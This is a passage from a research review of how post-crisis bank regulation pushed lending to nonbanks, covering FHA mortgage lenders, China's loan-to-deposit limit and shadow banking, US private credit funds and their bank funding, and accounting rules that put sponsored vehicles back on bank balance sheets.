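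From 2011 to 2015 the Justice Department sued several large banks over FHA loans, and those lawsuits, rather than the liquidity rule, might have driven the banks out as nonbanks moved in. But the department also sued large nonbanks, including Quicken Loans, and the result held among lenders with less than 2% of the market. Exposure to the rule also did not predict nonbank growth between 2011 and 2013, before regulators proposed it.

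The 22% can't simply be added to the 60% of nonbank growth that Buchak and colleagues attributed to regulation over a longer period. If higher resale prices led nonbanks to accept more applicants without cutting rates much, the researchers' model could have counted some of the resulting growth as an effect of the regulatory burden on banks.

### Who gained and who bore the risk?

Mortgage delinquencies rose in areas more exposed to the rule, so taxpayers, who back FHA loans, took on more credit risk. The rule was meant to protect banks from runs, but it also increased lending by firms that depend on warehouse credit and are exposed to a kind of run themselves. Kim, Laufer and colleagues (2018) warn that this credit is vulnerable to the same dynamics that cut off other short-term lending in the financial crisis.

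But more people also bought homes. Gete and Reher estimate that a ZIP code one standard deviation more exposed to the rule had a homeownership rate 4.2 percentage points higher in 2015. That seems too large for a rule that shifted 1.2 points of the mortgage market in two years, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

Banks that lost mortgage business also had money to lend elsewhere. Li, Lu and Zheng (2024), in *How Do Nonbank Mortgage Lenders Shape Bank Small Business Lending?*, used the same rule to study where that money went. They compared the same bank's lending across counties where nonbanks had made a larger or smaller share of FHA loans in 2013, so a change in the bank's overall strategy couldn't explain the result. Banks lent more to small businesses, and at lower interest rates, where nonbanks had taken more of the mortgage market. The effect was stronger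 where a bank had a branch, probably because staff there could get to know local firms. Counties with a larger nonbank share also gained more new companies and more jobs in industries that sell outside the local area.

The size of this shift is uncertain. The draft estimates that small-business lending would increase by 7.39% if nonbanks took over a county's whole mortgage market, but elsewhere it gives an 11.4% increase for each 1% rise in nonbanks' earlier FHA share. The second figure is implausible as written. It probably also describes a rise in nonbanks' share from zero to 100%, which would make the effect modest.

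Li and colleagues also disagree with Gete and Reher about total mortgage lending. Gete and Reher found that it rose in exposed ZIP codes, so nonbanks added credit. Li and colleagues found no increase in exposed counties, which would mean that nonbanks mostly replaced banks. If Li and colleagues are right, the rule's main benefit to borrowers may have gone to small businesses instead of home buyers.

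These results may not apply to other kinds of lending, where no government guarantee turns a nonbank's loan into an asset that banks can count as liquid. Doerr and Drehmann still consider it an open question whether liquidity rules have fuelled the growth of nonbanks in general.

### China's limit on lending

A 1995 law barred Chinese banks from lending more than 75% of their deposits. The law was meant to get banks to put the rest into liquid assets, although it didn't require them to. Regulators hardly enforced the limit until 2008, when they began checking banks' loan-to-deposit ratios at the end of each year. They moved to quarterly checks in late 2009 and monthly checks in late 2010. From mid-2011 they monitored the daily average, which left banks little room to lower their ratios temporarily for an inspection.

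A bank with 100 yuan of deposits and 86 yuan of loans could comply by cutting its loans by 11 yuan or by attracting nearly 15 yuan of new deposits. But the government also limited the interest rates that banks could pay on deposits, so the bank couldn't easily outbid its rivals. Hachem and Song argue that this combination triggered the growth of shadow banking in China. The US cap on deposit rates had similarly spurred the growth of money market funds in the 1970s.

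The bank could get around this by selling savers a wealth management product, a short-term investment that paid more than a deposit. It could keep both the product and the loans it financed off its balance sheet unless it formally guaranteed the investor's money. Savers generally believed that the bank would repay them even without a guarantee. Like conduits, these products moved loans off the bank's balance sheet without clearly moving the risk.

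With this method, the bank in the example would have to move far more than its 11 yuan of excess loans, because each yuan that savers switch out of deposits also lowers its lending limit. If it raises no new money, it must move 44 yuan of savings and 44 yuan of loans off its balance sheet, leaving 42 yuan of loans against 56 yuan of deposits. Taking savers from other banks is more attractive, and this competition is central to the best-known account of what happened next.

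### Did the limit increase lending?

*Liquidity Rules and Credit Booms* (Hachem and Song, 2016) argues that enforcing China's loan-to-deposit limit increased total credit. In 2007 the country's four largest banks (the Big Four) lent 62% of their deposits, while smaller banks lent 86%. The limit therefore constrained the smaller banks, which used wealth management products to draw savings away from the Big Four. Since smaller banks lent out more of each yuan, total lending rose. The Big Four responded with their own products. They also shifted lending from other banks to companies, which made it more expensive for the smaller banks to cover withdrawals.

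This explanation requires the Big Four to be large enough to influence interbank interest rates. To check, Hachem and Song obtained records of every trade in China's interbank repo market in June 2013. On 20 June, when rates jumped, state policy banks supplied 72% more money than on an average day. The Big Four more than offset this by switching from supplying money to absorbing it, and then lent some of it out at much higher rates.

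Hachem and Song fitted a model to the Chinese banking system of 2014, then loosened the lending limit to match its weak enforcement in 2007 and left everything else unchanged:

| Lending as a share of total savings | Weak enforcement, as in 2007 | Strict enforcement, as in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller banks, on the balance sheet | 38.9% | 33.8% |
| Smaller banks, off the balance sheet | 3% | 10% |
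| Big Four | 30.2% | 31.5% |
| Total | 72.1% | 75.3% |

In this model, smaller banks' ordinary lending fell by about 5 points while their off-balance-sheet lending rose by 7, so leakage exceeds 100% even before counting the Big Four's extra lending. Actual credit rose from 65% of savings to about 75%, so the limit explains roughly a third of the increase.

That third comes from a model, not a measurement. It depends on the market power of the Big Four. In a version of the model with only small banks, the limit still creates shadow banking, but total credit falls. The model also leaves two thirds of the boom to other causes, and the obvious candidate is the stimulus program that China announced in late 2008, just as enforcement tightened. VoxChina's *Fiscal Stimulus, Deposit Competition, and the Rise of Shadow Banking* describes research that treats stimulus and competition for deposits as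 central to the explanation.

Hachem and Song tested this rival explanation by adding changes in loan demand and the money supply to their model. Neither alone reproduced how interest rates on wealth management products had moved with interbank rates. Changes in the lending limit came closer. This is evidence that the limit played a role, but it doesn't show that the stimulus was unimportant for the amount of credit. Chen, Ren and Zha (2018) point to another trigger, tighter monetary policy. According to Ruan's *The Economics of Shadow Banking* (2017), they found that the response of small and medium-sized banks made that policy less effective.

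### Companies that lent like banks

Ruan studied another way around the limit, the entrusted loan, in which one company lends to another. Chinese law required a bank to administer the loan, but the lending company chose the borrower, set the terms and bore any loss. The bank collected only a fee, so the loan didn't count towards its limit.

Ruan collected data on these loans by hand from the annual reports of all nonfinancial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2011 to 2016. In an average year, about 16% of the companies made at least one entrusted loan. Most of these lenders were still ordinary businesses, with entrusted loans averaging 2.9% of their assets.

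Weak demand for credit reduces both bank loans and entrusted loans, which would distort a simple comparison of cities. Ruan therefore used the fact that some banks were already close to the limit at the end of 2010, having lent at least 70% of their deposits. Bank lending later grew more slowly in cities where these banks had more branches, although average income per person grew slightly faster there. To remove most of the influence of local demand, Ruan predicted each city's loan growth from its mix of branches in 2010 and the national growth of each type of bank.

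When this predicted growth was 1 percentage point lower, a listed company in the city was 1.3 percentage points more likely to make an entrusted loan. The lenders also earned more on their loans in cities with lower predicted growth, as one would expect if good borrowers there couldn't get enough credit from banks.

Companies with more cash were more likely to lend, while companies that had recently raised outside money were no more likely to. Ruan concludes that entrusted loans were unlikely to threaten financial stability, because a company lending its spare cash can absorb a loss without defaulting on anyone. This is a fair point about runs, and it distinguishes these loans from wealth management products. The original source of the money is less certain. A company may have had spare cash because it had borrowed cheaply from a bank in earlier years, and larger and state-owned companies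 were the most likely to lend.

Entrusted loans didn't fully replace the missing bank credit. Ruan found that in provinces where the constrained banks had more branches, companies raised more from entrusted loans and from stock and bond markets between 2013 and 2016, but total financing was still lower. This seems to contradict Hachem and Song's finding that the limit increased credit. Both could be right, because Ruan compared provinces with each other, which can't show whether credit rose across the whole country.

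### Could China reverse the shift?

Chinese regulators eased the lending limit in 2014 and dropped it as a binding rule in late 2015. The share of listed companies making entrusted loans had already fallen from 20.5% in 2013 to 15.5% in 2014, and it reached 12.1% in 2016. But shadow banking as a whole kept growing even after this original cause was removed, to about 25 trillion yuan in 2017 on the measure Ruan uses, ten times its size in 2007.

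In April 2018 China's central bank and other regulators issued rules for asset management products, including wealth management products. Banks could no longer promise investors their money back. They had to let a product's reported value move with the value of its assets, and they could not use a product to fund a loan that would outlast it. The rules also restricted products that invested in other products, an arrangement that had made it hard to see who held a loan. Regulators gave firms until the end of 2020 to adjust, then extended the deadline by a year. Separate rules issued in January 2018 limited the money that companies could use for entrusted loans.

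The sector shrank between the end of 2017 and the end of 2021. Central bank statistics show that entrusted loans, loans by trust companies and undiscounted bankers' acceptances (IOUs that a bank has guaranteed) fell in total from about 27 trillion yuan to 18 trillion. Trust loans fell by about half and entrusted loans by about a fifth, while ordinary bank loans grew by about 60%. Savers still held about 29 trillion yuan of wealth management products at the end of 2021, roughly as much as in 2017, but on terms that exposed them more openly to losses.

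The harm to borrowers is harder to measure. Private companies had relied on shadow credit more than state-owned companies, which banks preferred as customers. In 2018 Chinese companies defaulted on a record amount of bonds. Most of the companies that defaulted were private and could no longer refinance their debts. That year the government began pressing banks to lend more to private businesses. The economy was also slowing and a trade dispute with the United States had begun, so the new rules did not cause all of these defaults.

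China therefore shows that a determined regulator can shrink shadow banking substantially, but its regulators had advantages that others lack. The state controls the largest banks and could push them to replace some of the lost credit. The lending limit was also gone by then, so banks could take borrowers back. If regulators had cut off entrusted loans while the limit was still in force, companies in the provinces Ruan studied would have lost credit that was already too small to replace what the banks had stopped lending.

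## Why did private credit grow, and did its risk leave the banks?

American private credit has grown about fivefold since 2009, mainly by lending to mid-sized companies. The usual explanation, that banks had to hold more capital after the financial crisis, is at best incomplete, because private credit funds have far more capital relative to their assets than banks do. The funds also borrow much of their money from banks, so some of the risk may still be in the banks.

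### Who borrows, who lends and who invests

Private credit funds typically lend to companies that private equity firms have bought largely with debt. These loans are risky, and the median interest rate on them was 5.8 percentage points above the benchmark at the end of 2024, according to *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein, 2024, last revised February 2026).

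Their data come from business development companies (BDCs). A BDC is a fund that must put at least 70% of its investments into American companies that are private or have a small stock market value. It must also list its loans in quarterly filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Other private credit funds publish very little, so much of what economists know about the market comes from BDCs. At the end of 2024 there were 164 active BDCs, with $441 billion of assets. The table covers the 111 in the main sample, which come in three kinds:

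| Kind of BDC | How investors get their money back | Total assets | Median debt, share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual, not traded | The fund usually offers to buy back up to 5% of its shares each quarter, but its board can stop | $215 billion | 43% |
| Publicly traded | They sell their shares on a stock exchange | $147 billion | 53% |
| Fixed-term, not traded | They wait for the fund to wind up, list its shares or merge | $51 billion | 45% |

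Many investors in private credit are pension funds, endowments and other institutions that pay no tax, but individuals can also buy into BDCs. More individuals may soon invest in private credit through their retirement plans. In March 2026 the US Labor Department proposed legal protection for plans that follow a set process when they offer workers private credit investments, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2026).

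Estimates of the market's size depend on what they include. *Bank Lending to Private Credit* (Berrospide, Cai and colleagues, 2025) puts it at $1.34 trillion in the United States and nearly $2 trillion worldwide in mid-2024. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation gives $1.71 trillion for the United States in early 2025. *Two regional Fed banks to launch pilot survey of private credit market* (Ghosh, 2026) reported an estimate of $1.3 trillion in August 2026. The lower 2026 figure is therefore not evidence that the market has shrunk.

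### Did lending move to firms with less capital?

In the usual account, tougher capital requirements made risky company loans expensive for banks, so the lending moved to funds that could finance it with more debt. Berrospide and colleagues cite several studies that link private credit to bank regulation. One, by Avalos, Doerr and Pinter (2025), found that private credit tends to matter more in countries with stricter bank rules, but also in countries with lower interest rates and less efficient banks.

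The best-known support comes from Chernenko, Erel and Prilmeier's (2022) study of borrowing by publicly traded mid-sized companies. Companies with negative earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were about 35 percentage points less likely to borrow from banks than from nonbanks. This suggests that regulation pushes some borrowers out of banks. It is weaker evidence about capital requirements in particular, because the standard US risk weight is 100% whether or not the company makes money, although stress tests, which also affect large banks' capital requirements, do account for the borrower's risk. Supervisors who dislike loans to unprofitable companies could produce the same pattern.

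Chernenko and colleagues tested the usual account by calculating what each BDC's capital ratio would be if it were a bank. Suppose a fund has $90 million of loans, $8 million of shares in companies and $2 million of cash. It has promised to lend another $12 million, and it owes $52 million. The bank rules give the loans a weight of 100% and the shares 400%, and count half of the promised lending:

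Risk-weighted assets = (90 × 100%) + (8 × 400%) + (12 × 50%) = 128

The fund's equity is $48 million. Chernenko and colleagues deduct 2% of the loans to allow for losses, which leaves $46.2 million:

Capital ratio = 46.2 ÷ 128 = 36%

The fund is invented, but its 36% is also the median for the real BDCs, half of which were between 30% and 42%. The median for the large banks in the Federal Reserve's stress tests was 13%.

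The BDCs also did well in a version of those stress tests. In a simulated severe two-year recession, they lost an average of 16.6% of their assets on loans and investments and earned back 8.3% in income. Their capital ratios averaged 30.4% afterwards, against 9.9% for banks in the 2024 tests, and only one BDC fell below the 4.5% minimum. The assumed loss rates on BDC loans haven't been tested in a long recession with the market at its present size, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if actual losses were considerably higher.

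So, unlike the lending that banks moved to conduits, this lending did not go to firms with thinner capital. Chernenko and colleagues go further and argue that capital requirements in themselves do not impede bank lending, which seems too strong. Extra equity costs a bank part of the tax saving on its debt, but a BDC that distributes its income to investors pays no company tax on that income, so it has no such saving to lose. A BDC could therefore have nearly three times a bank's capital ratio and still win business when the bank's requirement rises.

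### Why would a bank rather lend to the fund?

A bank can lend to a mid-sized company itself, or lend to a fund that lends to the company. Chernenko and colleagues compared the two using return on equity, the measure that banks mainly use to judge lending opportunities:

Return on equity = (1 − tax rate) × (interest − expected losses − operating costs − debt share × cost of debt) ÷ equity share

Their estimates for late 2024, as percentages of the amount lent, were:

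| | Loan to a company | Loan to a private credit fund |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 11.03% | 7.18% |
| Expected losses | 1.60% | 0.01% |
| Operating costs | 1.38% | 0.20% |
| Cost of the bank's debt | 5.63% | 5.63% |
| Risk weight | 100% | 20% |
| Equity, at 20% of risk-weighted assets | 20% | 4% |
| Return on equity | 13.3% | 29.3% |

With a tax rate of 25%, the sums are:

Loan to a company = 75% × (11.03 − 1.60 − 1.38 − 80% × 5.63) ÷ 20% = 13.3%

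Loan to a fund = 75% × (7.18 − 0.01 − 0.20 − 96% × 5.63) ÷ 4% = 29.3%

A bank makes more profit per dollar lent to a company, about 2.7 cents after tax, than per dollar lent to a fund, about 1.2 cents. But $20 of equity supports only $100 of company loans, which earn $2.66, while it supports $500 of loans to funds, which earn $5.86.

Loans to funds return more than loans to companies because of their low 20% risk weight. If they had the same 100% weight as company loans, they would return only 9.2%, and the bank would earn more by lending to companies. On these figures, the two returns are equal when the weight on a fund loan is about 55%.

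A bank gets the low risk weight by lending to a separate vehicle that holds some of the fund's loans. It typically lends up to 65 cents for each dollar of sound loans that have first claim on the borrower's assets. The rules then treat the bank's loan as the safest slice of a securitization. Under Basel's formula, a bank loan with a 30% cushion of extra collateral keeps the minimum 20% weight until about 17% of the underlying loans have defaulted or fallen seriously behind. The bank bears losses only once they exceed the cushion, unlike the banks that David Jones described in 2000, which kept the first losses and shed the rest.

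The gap in returns is only a rough measure of the gain from fund loans. By the Modigliani-Miller argument, shareholders should expect a higher return when $4 of equity backs each $100 of loans than when $20 does. Chernenko and colleagues don't adjust for this, as they acknowledge, but they think the return on fund loans exceeds what shareholders would require under a broad range of assumptions. The leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, can also limit the gain. A bank that must hold equity equal to 5% of all its assets earns 24.3% on a fund loan.

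Competition among banks may not remove the high profit on lending to funds, because BDCs rarely change banks and three banks supplied 47% of the money that BDCs had drawn (Haque and Wang, 2026, *The Price of Bank Funding Behind Private Credit*). Haque and Wang compared loans that the same bank made in the same quarter to borrowers with the same internal credit rating. While the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates in 2022 and 2023, BDCs paid about 1.1 percentage points more than other borrowers, even though their loans had better collateral.

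Haque and Wang report that BDCs with more visible liquidity risk didn't pay a larger premium. This makes bargaining power a more likely explanation for at least some of the premium than payment for standing ready to provide cash in a crisis.

The return-on-equity comparison also implies that a bank short of capital will shift from lending to companies towards lending to nonbanks. Krainer, Vaghefi and Wang tested this in *Bank Lending to Nonbanks* (2025), using the US register of syndicated loans and three unexpected shocks to bank capital: the fall in oil prices from 2014 to 2016, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the surprise in the US version of Basel III that Irani and colleagues had also used.

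Banks hit harder by the Basel III surprise shifted lending from ordinary companies towards nonbanks. In the other two episodes, exposed banks cut credit to companies but not to nonbanks, and the shift was greater at banks with less spare capital. Nonbanks with bank funding also maintained their lending better than those without it. Krainer and colleagues studied many kinds of nonbanks, so their results don't measure the effect on private credit alone. The results do show that capital pressure can help nonbanks grow through the money banks lend them, as well as by making banks less competitive.

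### Taxes, supervisors and specialist lenders

Some banks manage private credit funds. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each run large BDCs, collecting fees while outside investors supply the equity. Chernenko and colleagues ask why a bank would do this instead of making the same loans with its own cheap funding.

Tax is part of Chernenko and colleagues' answer. A bank pays tax on the return on its equity, while a fund pays no company tax and many of its investors pay none either. With a 25% tax rate and equity of 20%, they value the fund's tax advantage at 25% × 20%, or 5% of the loans. But the bank can borrow more cheaply. A gap of 0.5 percentage points is worth 5.4% of the loans after tax, slightly more than the fund's tax advantage, and a gap of 1.55 points is worth 16.7%.

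Managing a fund is therefore the better choice only if the fund's annual operating costs are lower than the bank's, by just 0.03 percentage points in the first case but by 0.87 points in the second. The second saving would be very large, because a fund's total operating costs are about 1.38% a year.

Chernenko and colleagues think supervision could account for much of private credit's growth. In June 2024, the 26 American banks with more than $100 billion of assets had 347 unresolved supervisory findings between them, about two thirds of which concerned governance and controls. Only a third of these banks had satisfactory ratings in every category. Supervisors scrutinize risky loans more closely, and their 2013 guidance on leveraged lending singled out companies with debt above six times their earnings. Borrowers from Goldman Sachs BDC, a private credit fund, had debt averaging 6.2 times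 their earnings, even excluding the fifth of its portfolio for which the fund thought earnings might be the wrong measure of risk.

Chernenko and colleagues call the resulting shift "supervisory arbitrage". The idea is plausible, but they infer the cost of supervision from banks' choice to manage funds and don't observe what a bank would spend on the same loans. If banks manage funds for another reason, such as the fees investors are willing to pay, the method would overstate that cost.

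Private credit also grew for reasons that have little to do with bank rules. Jang, Kim and Sufi (2025), cited by Chernenko and colleagues, found that private credit funds specialize in companies that private equity firms own, often in larger cities and in industries with few physical assets to offer as collateral, and are not a general substitute for banks. A fund that knows the private equity firms well has an advantage in lending to these companies, and a bank's branches are of little help. Private lenders can also close a loan in weeks instead of months and tailor its terms, according to the Boston Fed study *Early Warning Signals in Private Credit?* (Fillat, Shen and Wang, 2026). Banks might never have made some of these loans, so counting all of them as business that banks lost would exaggerate the effect of regulation.

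Banks have also been moving away from this sort of lending for a long time. Buchak and co-authors found in 2024 that over about 25 years banks had shifted from risky loans towards relatively safe securities. Much of that shift came before Basel III. One possible reason is that banks' main advantage is that they can borrow cheaply, since depositors accept low interest in return for safety, and safe assets are a natural match for those deposits. A secured loan to a private credit fund suits such a bank better than a loan to an indebted software company.

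Unlike the mortgage research, these studies don't estimate how much of the growth each cause explains. There is good evidence that risk weights encourage banks to lend to funds, and fairly good evidence that supervision discourages the riskiest company loans. There is much less evidence that higher capital requirements caused most of the growth in private credit.

### How much do banks lend to private credit?

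Viral Acharya, Nicola Cetorelli and Bruce Tuckman argued in 2024 that economists should stop treating banks and nonbanks as separate sectors that compete for the same loans. According to Krainer and colleagues' summary of the argument, banks are shifting from lending directly to companies and households to lending to the nonbanks that serve them. Banks also give nonbanks credit lines, which they can draw on when they lose other funding.

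BDCs fit this description well. Bank loans make up about 40% of the average BDC's debt, up from about 20% a decade ago, according to Haque and Wang. Using a different sample and method, Chernenko and colleagues put the average share at 67%.

The most careful estimate of the total comes from Berrospide and colleagues, who searched the loan records of the largest US banks for BDCs and private credit funds. Commitments rose from about $8 billion at the start of 2013 to about $95 billion at the end of 2024. Much larger numbers are in circulation, mostly because they include other borrowers:

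| What the figure counts | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Loans that private credit funds and BDCs had drawn from the largest US banks | End of 2024 | $56 billion |
| The same, plus credit they could still draw | End of 2024 | $95 billion |
| Commitments to private credit and private equity firms | End of 2024 | $322 billion |
| US banks' commitments to private equity funds and "business credit intermediaries" | Early 2026 | $1.3 trillion |
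| US banks' commitments to all nonbanks | Early 2026 | $2.7 trillion |

The last two rows come from *Bank Lending to Non-Bank Financial Intermediaries* (Leigh, Levin and Talbi, 2026), which uses data from a new, more detailed reporting form. "Business credit intermediaries" is a broad category that also includes securitization vehicles, so the $1.3 trillion doesn't measure lending to private credit alone. The new form also led banks to relabel some old loans as loans to nonbanks. Drawn loans to nonbanks rose by about $500 billion between late 2024 and early 2026, but Leigh and colleagues couldn't tell how much of that was new lending.

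The $95 billion figure is too low as a total because it leaves out foreign banks and smaller American ones. Berrospide and colleagues estimate that all lenders had committed about $87 billion to BDCs alone in early 2024, compared with $56 billion from the largest US banks. The OFR (2026), a US Treasury research office, found estimates of lending to private credit ranging from under $100 billion to over $500 billion.

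### When would the banks lose money?

If a fund's vehicle holds $100 million of company loans and has borrowed $65 million from a bank, the fund's investors bear the first $35 million of losses. With a recovery of 60 cents on each defaulted dollar, $87.5 million of the loans would have to default before the bank lost anything.

Banks had no such protection in 2007, when they had guaranteed most of their conduits' debt. Private credit has moved the first and most likely losses to the funds' investors, while the banks have kept the risk of an extreme loss. This reduces a bank's risk on a single well-secured loan, but a bank that then makes five times as many of these loans offsets some of that reduction.

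Only about 0.1% of banks' loans to nonbanks were in default in early 2026, compared with 1.4% of ordinary business loans, according to Leigh and colleagues. But one would expect few defaults on loans with a large cushion, even if trouble was building among the companies the nonbanks lend to. The default rate on the banks' loans is therefore a poor measure of how much of the cushion is left.

Banks could also come under strain without any loan losses if funds drew on all their credit lines at once. Berrospide and colleagues estimated the effect of private credit funds and BDCs drawing everything they could, an extra $36 billion. The banks' common equity ratio would fall from 13.02% to about 13.00%, because banks need more capital for drawn loans than for undrawn lines. Their liquidity coverage ratio would fall from 122% to 121%. The liquidity ratio would fall so little partly because the liquidity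 rule already makes banks hold liquid assets against 40% of these undrawn lines. If private equity funds also drew everything they could, the extra borrowing would total $134 billion and the two ratios would fall to 12.94% and 120%.

On this evidence, private credit could not bring down the large banks by itself. Banks would be at greater risk in a crisis where many kinds of borrower wanted cash in the same week. At the end of 2024 they had commitments of $2.2 trillion to other nonbanks and $4.2 trillion to ordinary companies, so private credit would add little to a demand that might already be more than banks could meet. Averages also understate the exposure of the banks that lend the most, since five of the largest US banks accounted for about 60% of the commitments to private credit.

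Risk can also return to the banks through synthetic risk transfers, in which a bank keeps a pool of loans and pays investors to cover the first losses on it. Suppose a private credit fund agrees to cover the first $10 million of losses on a bank's $100 million pool, and borrows $6 million of that from other banks. The first bank needs less capital because it has this protection. But if losses reach $10 million, the fund's own investors can absorb only $4 million, and the other banks may lose the $6 million they lent. Berrospide and colleagues warn that some of the risk in these deals therefore stays in the banking system, although they don't estimate how much.

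### Nonbanks inside banking groups

A US bank holding company owns one or more banks and may also own nonbanks, such as finance companies and broker-dealers. A substantial share of US nonbank activity takes place inside these holding companies, according to *Capitalizing on Nonbanks* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog.

*Regulatory Arbitrage Within the Firm* (Cetorelli and Kundu, 2026) studies how groups that own both banks and nonbank subsidiaries responded to Basel III, comparing groups whose structures differed in complexity beforehand. The groups met the tougher requirements on their banks by moving equity out of their nonbank subsidiaries. They didn't raise new capital, and the capital of the group as a whole stayed the same.

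In a hypothetical example, a group owns a bank with $80 million of equity and a finance company with $60 million. When a new rule requires the bank to have $100 million, the group moves $20 million from the finance company to the bank. The finance company now has $40 million, and the group's total is still $140 million. If the finance company then loses $60 million, which its original equity would have covered, the group must either provide $20 million to cover the shortfall or let the company fail.

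Cetorelli and Kundu found that the banks became safer, while their nonbank subsidiaries became more fragile and shifted towards riskier lending. They also simulated losses on nonbank assets as large as those of 2008. If holding companies rescued their nonbank subsidiaries, 4–6% would use up their capital buffers, according to the May 2026 version of the paper. For the most exposed groups, the risk from the nonbanks could outweigh all of the bank's gains in safety.

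These results depend on parents choosing to rescue their subsidiaries, and most groups would survive even after a rescue. They also apply to companies that the group owns. When a bank only manages a BDC, outside investors own most of the fund and bear most of its losses. Still, a supervisor who looked only at the bank's capital ratio would overestimate how much safer Basel III had made the group.

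### The defaults and withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Tricolor, an American company that made car loans to people with poor credit, and First Brands, an American car-parts maker, went bankrupt. Creditors suspected both of pledging the same assets to more than one lender. Tricolor was a nonbank that borrowed from banks, and JPMorgan lost $170 million on it. Extra collateral does not protect a bank if the collateral doesn't exist or if another lender also has a claim to it.

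By March 2026, a string of further failures had caused losses on loans to nonbanks and made bank shareholders nervous, according to *Private Credit Makes Bank Investors Antsy, Too*, a Bloomberg opinion column (Davies, 2026).

Investors in some BDCs also began asking for their money back at a faster rate in 2026. Ghosh attributes this to worries about competition and falling returns, and to fears that artificial intelligence would disrupt the software businesses that BDCs had lent to. Loans to software and internet companies make up about 20% of the median BDC's lending, and more than a third at some BDCs, according to Fillat and colleagues.

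These withdrawals differ from a bank run because the fund can limit them. If investors ask to sell back 12% of a perpetual BDC's shares and the fund buys only 5%, each investor gets a little over 40% of what they requested and has to wait for the rest. The fund doesn't have to sell its loans in a hurry. But a limit can also encourage requests, because investors who expect a wait have a reason to ask early.

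Even buybacks within the 5% limit can use up a fund's spare cash. The median perpetual BDC has debt of about 43% of its assets, so buying back 5% of its shares costs nearly 3% of its assets, and it holds only about 2.5% in cash. It can also use loan repayments and money from new investors, but if both slow down, the obvious source is its bank credit line. Investor withdrawals could then increase the fund's borrowing from banks. But in an April 2026 survey by the Federal Reserve, large and regional banks reported tighter standards for lending to such funds, while the funds' demand for credit had risen.

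The companies that borrow from BDCs also show signs of strain. Fillat and colleagues examined the filings of 168 BDCs and found that the share of loans with payment-in-kind interest, which the borrower adds to its debt instead of paying in cash, rose from about 6% in early 2022 to about 10% in early 2026. A company that defers 2 percentage points of interest a year on a $100 million loan owes about $106 million after three years. Some growing companies choose this arrangement when they first borrow, but the increase appeared in nearly every industry, which suggests a wider shortage of cash.

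The gap between BDC loan rates and the benchmark narrowed by about 1 percentage point over two years, even though borrowers were weakening. Fillat and colleagues suggest that competition among lenders pushed rates down, or that some lenders cut rates to keep struggling borrowers from defaulting.

Despite the strain, BDCs on average continued to value their loans at close to what they had paid, while their share prices fell about 20% relative to the wider stock market between early 2025 and mid-2026. Few of these loans trade, so a BDC relies heavily on its own models to value them. Its valuations may be right and stock investors too pessimistic, but a bank that lends against the loans needs those valuations to be accurate.

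DiMauro (2026) reported on 5 October, in *Private-credit worries spur Fed review*, that the New York Fed had sent officials to several big banks to review their loans to private credit firms. The officials asked how the banks valued the loans, how good the collateral was and how large the banks' total exposure was.

A few days earlier, on 1 October, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook had said that private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system for now, though she wanted more information about the market (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). In November 2025, she had urged officials to watch how unexpected losses in private credit might spread to the wider financial system through its links with indebted firms (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Fed's Cook Keeping Close Eye on Private Credit, Asset Valuations*).

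Cook's calmer view is compatible with the New York Fed's review. The estimates that make private credit look harmless to banks assume that the collateral is worth roughly what the funds report, and the officials were checking whether the banks had good reason to believe that.

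## How did regulators extend bank-style rules to more firms?

Since the financial crisis, regulators have extended bank-style rules in two ways. First, they required banks to hold capital and liquid assets against the vehicles those banks sponsor, which largely closed the loophole that conduits used in 2007. Second, Congress let a council of US regulators place individual nonbanks under Federal Reserve supervision. The council chose four companies, all of which had left supervision by the end of 2018. The New York Fed doesn't supervise private credit funds, so its officials had to ask banks about them.

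### Putting vehicles back on the balance sheet

In June 2009, the US Financial Accounting Standards Board replaced the expected-loss test that had let banks keep conduits off their balance sheets with a test of control and exposure. From the start of 2010, most companies had to consolidate a vehicle if they directed the activities that most affected its results and stood to bear losses or receive gains that could be significant to it. A bank that chose a conduit's assets and guaranteed its commercial paper met both conditions, regardless of who held the expected loss.

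The board also abolished an exemption for passive securitization vehicles. Citigroup added about $137 billion of assets to its balance sheet on 1 January 2010, mostly credit card loans it had securitized.

The new accounting standard alone would not have raised banks' risk-based capital requirements for conduits, because US regulators had stopped tying those requirements to accounting treatment in 2004. They restored the link in January 2010 and gave banks up to a year to adjust. For a $1 billion conduit with a short-term liquidity guarantee, the requirement rose from $8 million to $80 million. The Basel Committee also raised the share of such a guarantee that counts toward capital requirements under its standard method, from 20% to 50% in 2009 and then to 100% in securitization rules that took effect in 2018.

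The liquidity coverage ratio may have hurt the business even more. A bank must assume that investors will refuse to renew any of its conduit's paper that falls due within 30 days. If half of a $1 billion conduit's paper falls due in that time, the bank needs $500 million of liquid assets. If holding those assets costs 0.5% of their value a year, the total is $2.5 million, while banks used to earn about $1 million in fees on a conduit of this size.

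Asset-backed commercial paper outstanding in the US fell from $1.3 trillion in mid-2007 to roughly $250 billion by 2015. Most of the fall came before 2010 because investors stopped buying, so the new rules did not cause it. There is better evidence for the rules' effect in the long credit expansion that followed, when the market didn't recover, although later rules for money market funds also drove away many buyers. SIVs had disappeared by the end of 2008. The surviving conduits mostly finance bank customers' unpaid invoices and consumer loans, with full backing from the sponsor.

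### Rescues that no contract requires

In 2007 some banks rescued investment vehicles that they had little or no legal duty to support. HSBC took on two structured investment vehicles with about $45 billion of assets in November, and Citigroup took on seven with $49 billion in December. A bank may do this to protect its reputation with investors whose money it will need again. The Basel Committee calls the danger that a bank will provide such support "step-in risk".

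In its 2017 guidelines, the Basel Committee asks banks to identify the entities they might feel obliged to rescue, estimate the support each could need, and report the results to supervisors. One warning sign is that the entity carries the bank's name. Supervisors can act on these reports, for instance by treating the entity as part of the bank, but the guidelines contain no automatic capital charge.

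Such a charge would have been hard to set. About a sixth of SIV paper was in default by the end of 2008, so many sponsors did not step in, and nobody could have been sure beforehand which ones would. A charge might also have encouraged investors to count on a rescue. But without one, regulators rely heavily on banks to admit that they might pay for losses they have no obligation to cover.

### Limits on lending to nonbanks

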